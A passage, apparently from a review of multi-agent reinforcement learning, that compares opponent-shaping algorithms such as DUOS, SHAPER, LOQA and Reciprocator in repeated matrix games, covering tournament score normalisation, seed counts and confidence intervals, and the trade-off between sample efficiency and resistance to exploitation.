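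Normalisation also makes the gap between two algorithms depend on how widely scores are spread in each game. In Chicken, where all the scores lie within 0.22 points of each other, DUOS earned 0.17 points more than SHAPER, which became a gap of 0.80 after rescaling. In Stag Hunt, where the scores span 0.91 points, SHAPER earned 0.16 more than DUOS, which became a gap of only 0.18.

DUOS has the highest mean score overall only because Chicken is included. Over the other four games, SHAPER's mean is 0.88 and DUOS's is 0.81. Averaging places across all five games also puts SHAPER narrowly ahead, at 2.6 compared with 2.8. The claim that DUOS is the best overall entrant therefore depends on the scoring method, but its first place on points in the prisoner's dilemma is more secure.

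Even a poor entrant can change the other entrants' normalised scores. When Lee and colleagues rescored the Coin Game without Reciprocator, the order of the other four stayed the same. But DUOS's normalised score would fall from 0.68 to 0.55, because the naive learner would set the bottom of the scale. Fixed reference points avoid this problem. In Chicken, for instance, 0 could stand for the security value of 1 point and 1 for the mutual cooperation payoff of 3 points. The gap between DUOS and SHAPER would then be 0.09 instead of 0.80.

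The length of a lifetime mattered less for the final version of DUOS:

| Game | Score after 10 matches | Score after 50 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.95 (1st) | 2.18 (1st) |
| Matching pennies | 0.05 (2nd) | 0.07 (2nd) |
| Chicken | 1.36 (2nd) | 1.52 (3rd) |
| Stag Hunt | 3.05 (6th) | 3.42 (5th) |

It never moved by more than one place, although an earlier version moved by two in both the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies.

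### How many seeds, and which intervals

The same algorithm can learn different policies from different random seeds, so the number of independently trained copies limits what a tournament can establish. Playing more matches measures those copies more precisely but does not reveal what another training run would produce. If the results of n seeds have a standard deviation s and are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval for their mean extends t × s/√n on each side, where t is larger for small samples:

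| Seeds | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 s |
| 5 | 1.24 s |
| 10 | 0.72 s |
| 20 | 0.47 s |

Going from three seeds to five halves the width of the confidence interval. In the matrix games, Lee and colleagues used five seeds for most trained methods but three for SHAPER. They used three for all trained methods in the Coin Game.

The number of seeds needed depends on the difference one wants to detect. When two versions of a method share the same seeds, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d takes about (2.8 × s/d)² seeds, where s is now the standard deviation of the paired differences. In the prisoner's dilemma, training DUOS against exploiters changed its tournament score by +0.02, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.19. That implies an s of about 0.14, so it would take about 15 seeds to detect a difference of 0.1 and about 60 to detect one of 0.05. In matching pennies,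 five seeds were enough to detect a change of +0.043, with an interval from 0.022 to 0.065.

Papers should also state what their error bars represent. Duque and colleagues show one standard deviation for their prisoner's dilemma policies, Zhou and colleagues show the standard error over eight seeds, and Zhao and colleagues show 95% intervals over ten. If results varied equally between seeds in all three papers, the bars would extend 1.00, 0.35 and 0.72 standard deviations from the mean, and the paper with the fewest seeds would have the shortest bars.

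Lee and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the normalised scores. The program draws a new set of seeds from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes every score and the normalisation. It does this 2,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Because the program redoes the normalisation each time, the range also reflects uncertainty about which entrants set the top and bottom of the scale.

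However, the method is unreliable with three seeds. A resample consists of the worst seed drawn three times in one case out of 27, or 3.7% of the time. This is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end, so the interval for a single method's average runs from its worst seed to its best. If results vary symmetrically around the true average, all three seeds fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the 95% interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. A t-interval is wider, and its coverage is closer to 95% if the results are roughly normal.

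The most useful interval for comparing two entrants is one for the difference between their means, which can be found by computing that difference in every bootstrap sample. The separate intervals for DUOS and SHAPER, which meet at 0.78, do not directly show how certain the gap is. An interval for the difference would still cover only variation between training runs. Dropping Chicken raises SHAPER's mean by 0.17, more than twice the distance from its reported mean to either end of its interval, so the choice of games creates more uncertainty here than the choice of seeds.

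### Organisers who enter their own method

Lee and colleagues designed the tournament and also entered DUOS, so they had a stake in the result. Several of their choices worked against their method. They set the pass marks in advance, and they added SHAPER to Chicken even though DUOS lost first place as a result. They also entered DUOS in Chicken and Stag Hunt with a rule trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, while M-FOS and SHAPER had trained on each game.

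DUOS still had an advantage that is harder to measure. Its designers developed it for 20-round matches, the length used in the tournament, while its rivals mostly kept settings that their authors had chosen for other formats. SHAPER's failed check suggests that moving a method to a new format can hurt its performance. Organisers could reduce this advantage by giving every method the same budget for tuning in the tournament's format, inviting the original authors to submit entries, or including a game that nobody has used during development.

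## Trading sample efficiency against exploitation resistance

A tournament cannot determine whether a user should choose an algorithm that needs less training or one that is harder to exploit. The choice is easy when one algorithm dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one. A user should then prefer it regardless of how the criteria are weighted. Both algorithms must first reach the stated level of cooperation, because otherwise always defecting would dominate nearly every other algorithm.

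One algorithm dominates another less often than it first appears. In the Coin Game, LOQA trained in 2 hours and POLA in 8, but LOQA lost 0.05 points per step to an opponent that always defected, while POLA lost 0.03, so neither strictly dominates. The difference in losses is one point over a 50-step game, and a user who considers that negligible could still treat LOQA as dominant.

Best Response Shaping trained for 48 hours on only half of a graphics processor and lost 0.11 to the defector. LOQA does better on both measures. But two copies of LOQA average 0.30 points per step, while two copies of Best Response Shaping average 0.33, so a user who requires at least 0.32 would have to exclude LOQA before comparing the algorithms on other measures.

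The comparison also depends on which opponents are tested. POLA trains faster than Best Response Shaping and loses less to a constant defector, so it is better on both criteria when the defector is the only opponent. It loses that overall advantage when tree search is added, because tree search exploited POLA but cooperated with Best Response Shaping. An algorithm that does at least as well as another against every opponent tested may do worse against a new one, so a claim of dominance based on one or two opponents is provisional.

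Theorists avoid this problem by comparing algorithms against every possible opponent. However, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' definition of dominance for learning algorithms leaves out sample efficiency, because it counts only payoff differences that keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. An algorithm that needs a million rounds to learn can tie with one that needs a hundred, since the loss from a fixed learning period disappears from a long-run average.

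### Assumptions, costs and tests

The table below lists each method's assumptions about its opponent, the resources it needs, and its results against three kinds of opponent. An empty cell means there is no test to report.

| Method | Assumption about the opponent | Cost | Constant defector | Opponent trained or searching against the frozen policy | Opponent that exploits its learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
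| LOLA | Takes one naive gradient step | 4,000 games per batch | | | M-FOS exploits it |
| POLA | Takes a larger naive step | 8 hours, Coin Game | Loses 0.03 | Tree search exploits it | |
| M-FOS | Learns like its training partners | 419 million policy choices, prisoner's dilemma | | | |
| SHAPER | Learns like its training partners | 10 billion rounds, prisoner's dilemma | | | |
| DUOS | None built into the rule | 9.4 billion rounds, prisoner's dilemma | | | Exploiter gains 0.078 over tit-for-tat |
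| Best Response Shaping | Plays a best response | 48 hours, Coin Game | Loses 0.11 | Tree search cooperates | |
| LOQA | Favours actions with higher values | 2 hours, Coin Game | Loses 0.05 | | |
| Advantage Alignment | Favours actions with higher values | 30 minutes, Coin Game | Loses little | Selfish learner cooperates (language models) | |
| Reciprocator | Responds to its own returns, which the agent sees | 2 million practice rounds per deployment | | | M-FOS gains 0.02 over mutual cooperation |
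| No-swap-regret learning | None | 1.1 million matches for a regret of 0.1 over 32 policies | Security value, in the long run (proof) | | Stackelberg value at most, in the long run (proof) |

The table lists the methods' training requirements in different units, so it cannot be used to rank them by sample efficiency. No row has an entry in all three of the last columns, so there is not yet enough evidence to claim that one of these methods dominates another against all three kinds of opponent. LOLA and POLA state their assumptions in a formula, while M-FOS and SHAPER learn theirs from their training partners, which requires experience with those partners.

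### The cost of training against exploiters

DUOS is the one method here for which published settings make it possible to work out what extra resistance costs. For the base rule that Lee and colleagues trained in the prisoner's dilemma and the six cycles of exploiter training that followed, the numbers of lifetimes are:

| Stage | Calculation | Lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Base rule | 800 steps × 4 opponent types × 128 | 409,600 |
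| Further training of the rule | 6 × 200 steps × 4 opponent types × 128 | 614,400 |
| Exploiters | 6 × 150 iterations × 64 changes × 2 × 32 | 3,686,400 |
| Total | | 4,710,400 |

In each iteration, the program tries 64 random changes to the exploiter's network. It tries each change and its opposite, which accounts for the factor of 2, and plays 32 lifetimes with each. The total is 11.5 times that of the base rule, and the exploiters account for 78% of it. Choosing the mixture of exploiters takes another 18,432 lifetimes (36 pairings of 512 each), which adds less than half a percent.

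Measuring exploitability also takes many samples. For the final test, Lee and colleagues trained a new exploiter for 300 iterations. With the other settings unchanged, that takes 1.2 million lifetimes, three times as many as the base rule. A developer who cannot collect enough samples to train against exploiters may therefore be unable to collect enough to test against them well.

The 4.3 million extra lifetimes reduced the exploitability score by 0.232 in matching pennies but only 0.029 in the prisoner's dilemma. That is about 185,000 lifetimes for each 0.01 reduction in matching pennies and about 1.5 million in the prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma figure could be far higher, since the true reduction may be zero. In matching pennies, the two seats have separate rules, so a developer who needs to play both needs twice as many extra lifetimes.

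The extra training in the prisoner's dilemma did help in Stag Hunt. When Lee and colleagues entered the resulting rule in that game without retraining, it scored 0.136 points per round more than the base rule after 10 matches (interval 0.060 to 0.213). After 50 matches the difference was 0.178, but the interval included zero. They detected no difference in Chicken.

To decide whether the extra training is worthwhile, a user can compare its cost with

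g × q × T,

where g is the reduction in points lost per round to an exploiter, q is the share of opponents that are exploiters, and T is the number of rounds the agent will play. In matching pennies, g is 0.232, because one player's gain is the other's loss. If one opponent in a hundred is a trained exploiter, a million rounds of play save about 2,300 points.

Exploiter training, however, requires 8.6 billion rounds. These would take less than five hours at the speed of LOQA's training, about half a million simulated rounds per second, but more than 270 years with a partner that plays one round per second. Exploiter training is therefore practical only where a fast simulator exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, the exploitability score cannot be used in place of g, because the exploiter's gain differs from the agent's loss.

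### A break-even between training and practice

DUOS does all its unscored training before deployment, while Reciprocator, as Lee and colleagues ran it, practises during deployment. A user can compare them by working out how many deployments it takes for Reciprocator's total practice to equal DUOS's unscored training.

At 2,000 rounds per lifetime, the whole training of DUOS takes about 9.4 billion rounds. Reciprocator's practice matches take about 2 million rounds per deployment. The break-even is

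9.42 billion / 2.05 million ≈ 4,600 deployments.

Reciprocator uses fewer total rounds than DUOS below that number of deployments and more above it. The base rule alone takes 819 million rounds to train and breaks even at 400 deployments. Training against exploiters multiplies DUOS's training rounds by 11.5, so it also multiplies the number of deployments needed to justify DUOS by 11.5.

These figures are calculated from published settings, and the two methods do not perform equally well. DUOS averaged 2.18 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma tournament and Reciprocator averaged 1.64, so some users would choose DUOS even for well under 4,600 deployments. Lee and colleagues also chose the number of practice matches. If a tenth as many worked equally well, the break-even would rise to 46,000 deployments.

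The break-even also applies only if the user has a copy of the opponent's policy for Reciprocator to practise against, because a real opponent will rarely play 2 million practice rounds. DUOS has a separate rule for each game, so someone who needs it for several games must reach 4,600 deployments in each to break even, unless a rule transfers well enough to skip the retraining.

### When resistance lowers the return

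Resistance can also cost points during play. In Chicken, two drivers earn 3 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 4. Lee and colleagues compared a DUOS rule trained on Chicken with one transferred from the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Trained on Chicken | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Average score against five opponents | 2.105 | 1.810 |
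| Own payoff against M-FOS | 0.979 | 0.108 |
| M-FOS's payoff | 3.87 | 0.30 |
| Payoff with a copy | 2.903 | 2.920 |
| Exploitability | 0.885 | 0.020 |

M-FOS hardly ever swerves. The Chicken-trained rule yields to it and earns about 1, while the transferred rule keeps driving straight and usually crashes. M-FOS alone accounts for 59% of the difference in average score. But yielding also makes the trained rule easy to exploit. Its exploitability is 0.885, which is nearly as bad as possible for an agent that gives way. An agent that always swerves would score 1, because an exploiter would earn 4 from it and tit-for-tat would earn 3.

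The training method may have taught the rule to yield in Chicken. In each cycle, the exploiter stays fixed while the rule trains to raise its return. If the exploiter never swerves, the rule's best reply is to swerve, and learning to do so lets the next exploiter earn more against it. This explanation is untested because Lee and colleagues measured exploitability before and after exploiter training only in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies.

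Whether the transferred rule is safer depends on the definition of safety. Swerving guarantees at least 1 point, so the transferred rule's 0.108 against M-FOS is a large security loss, while the trained rule falls only 0.021 short of the guarantee. Exploitability measures the opponent's gain, and a crash lowers both drivers' payoffs, so a rule that crashes often can still have an excellent exploitability score.

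Choosing between the two rules therefore requires an estimate of how many opponents would adapt. Suppose that a share q of opponents never swerves and the rest play a best response to the rule they face. Both kinds drive straight against the yielding rule, which earns 0.98. The firm rule earns 0.11 against those that never swerve. Against the others it might earn about 2.9, if they cooperate as its copies do. The firm rule then does better when

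0.11q + 2.9(1 − q) > 0.98,

which holds if q is below about 69%. The 2.9 is an assumption, because Lee and colleagues report how much the exploiter gains but not what the rule itself earns against it.

In Stag Hunt, return and exploitation resistance did not conflict. The rule trained on that game had a higher return than the transferred rule (3.667 against 3.415) and lower exploitability (0.022 against 0.035). The exploitability difference had the same direction in all five training runs, although its interval just includes zero. But the trained rule needed its own run of about 9.4 billion rounds, which the transferred rule did not, so neither rule is better on return, resistance and sample efficiency together.

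### Whether the two criteria must conflict

A small change to an earlier example shows how a conflict can arise. A learner chooses between always defecting and always cooperating before each 20-round match of the prisoner's dilemma. It now waits until its opponent has played tit-for-tat for m matches in a row before it starts to cooperate, and returns to defection after one match against a defector. An opponent can attack it by playing tit-for-tat for m matches and then defecting for one. The last column gives the total points the learner forgoes by waiting if its partner really does play tit-for-tat throughout:

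| Matches it waits, m | Learner earns under attack | Opponent earns | Points forgone with an honest partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.98 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 72 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 180 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.32 | 360 |

Waiting five matches brings the learner up to its security value but makes it five times slower to cooperate with an honest partner.

The conflict exists only because the learner has two policies to choose from. If it played tit-for-tat from the first match, it would earn 3 per round with an honest partner and 0.95 against a defector. An agent that already knows a good reciprocal policy can therefore cooperate quickly and resist exploitation. In larger games nobody can write tit-for-tat down in advance, so what matters is how much experience an agent needs to discover it.

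The in-context agents of Weis and colleagues are evidence that vulnerability can help agents discover cooperation. They learned to cooperate only when training gave them a reason to adapt to their partner within a match, and that adaptation made an early version easy to extort. Learning to cooperate in this setting therefore required some openness to influence, but that does not mean the finished policy has to be easy to exploit. Tit-for-tat, for example, responds to its partner in every round and still lets a defector gain very little.

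A theoretical result limits how far any method can go without assumptions. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, define a form of regret that allows for the opponents' reactions:

regret = loss from what the player did − loss from the best alternative strategies in hindsight.

In the second term, the opponents keep their strategies but respond to the new history, so their moves can change. Two players who both use tit-for-tat have low regret by this measure, while under ordinary regret, their cooperation counts as a continuing mistake.

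If opponents can react to the whole history in any way, this regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case. For example, an opponent might secretly pick one of the two opening moves at random. If the learner opens with that move, the opponent plays tit-for-tat forever. Otherwise it defects forever, whatever the learner does later. The learner guesses wrong half the time and then earns 1 per round instead of 3, so its average shortfall is about 1 point per round however long the match lasts.

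Liu and colleagues show that keeping this regret low requires limits on how much of the past the opponents' strategies depend on, how much memory the alternative strategies have, and how much those alternatives vary over time. An opponent that soon forgets gives the learner another chance after a bad start. An algorithm that guarantees a near-best return must therefore assume something about its opponents. Guaranteeing the security value requires no such assumption, since always defecting achieves it.

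The effect of a false assumption about an opponent depends on whether the algorithm uses it only in training or also during play. LOQA assumes in training that its opponent favours actions with higher values, and Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot shape opponents that do not. A constant defector is such an opponent, but the trained policy still loses little to it, because retaliation limits the loss whether or not the assumption is true. LOLA can keep using its assumption in every update during play, and M-FOS exploited it by steering those updates. Developers can test a frozen policy against many opponents before deployment, but opponents can still exploit an assumption that guides learning during play.

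LOQA and Advantage Alignment are the best evidence that an algorithm need not trade sample efficiency against exploitation resistance. Both train faster than POLA and lose little to agents that always defect. However, they use less computing time, not necessarily less experience, and LOQA has not played against tree search. The code for the LOQA agents and for the league that included tree search is public, so that experiment should be fairly easy to run.

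Zhou and colleagues present Reciprocator as both sample-efficient and resistant to exploitation. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. M-FOS scored −0.98 against Reciprocator, which scored −1.06. Against a naive learner, M-FOS scored −0.65 and the learner scored −1.88.

Reciprocator resisted exploitation less well in the tournament by Lee and colleagues, where it earned 1.55 in the prisoner's dilemma against 2.61 for M-FOS. On a scale from 0% for mutual defection to 100% for mutual cooperation, Reciprocator scored 94% in its own paper but 28% in the tournament. In Chicken, M-FOS earned 3.23 and Reciprocator 0.82, which is exploitation by all three definitions. Reciprocator may have had too little time to learn in the tournament, because Lee and colleagues used short sampled matches, whereas Zhou and colleagues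 used exact payoffs.

Slow learning can also protect an agent by increasing the computation needed to attack it. Zhou and colleagues did not run a full tournament with sampled games, partly because Reciprocator converges so slowly that collecting M-FOS's training episodes against it would have taken too much computation. Slow convergence protects Reciprocator only from opponents with limited computing resources, and it makes the agent's weaknesses harder for its developers to find.

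Resisting exploitation does not always reduce long-run performance. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that algorithms with low profile swap regret, which no opponent can manipulate, are also Pareto-optimal. For any algorithm whose profile swap regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, there is some opponent against which the resistant algorithms earn strictly more. The proof concerns averages over unlimited play, so it does not show how many rounds the resistant algorithms need.

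Proving that the trade-off is necessary would require a lower bound on the experience needed for a given level of resistance. Fung and colleagues derived an upper bound for R-FOS, which does not provide one. An experiment could at least trace the trade-off for one algorithm by measuring its exploitability after different amounts of training. The published results for DUOS give two such points per game, but by the later point the algorithm had also trained with a wider range of partners.
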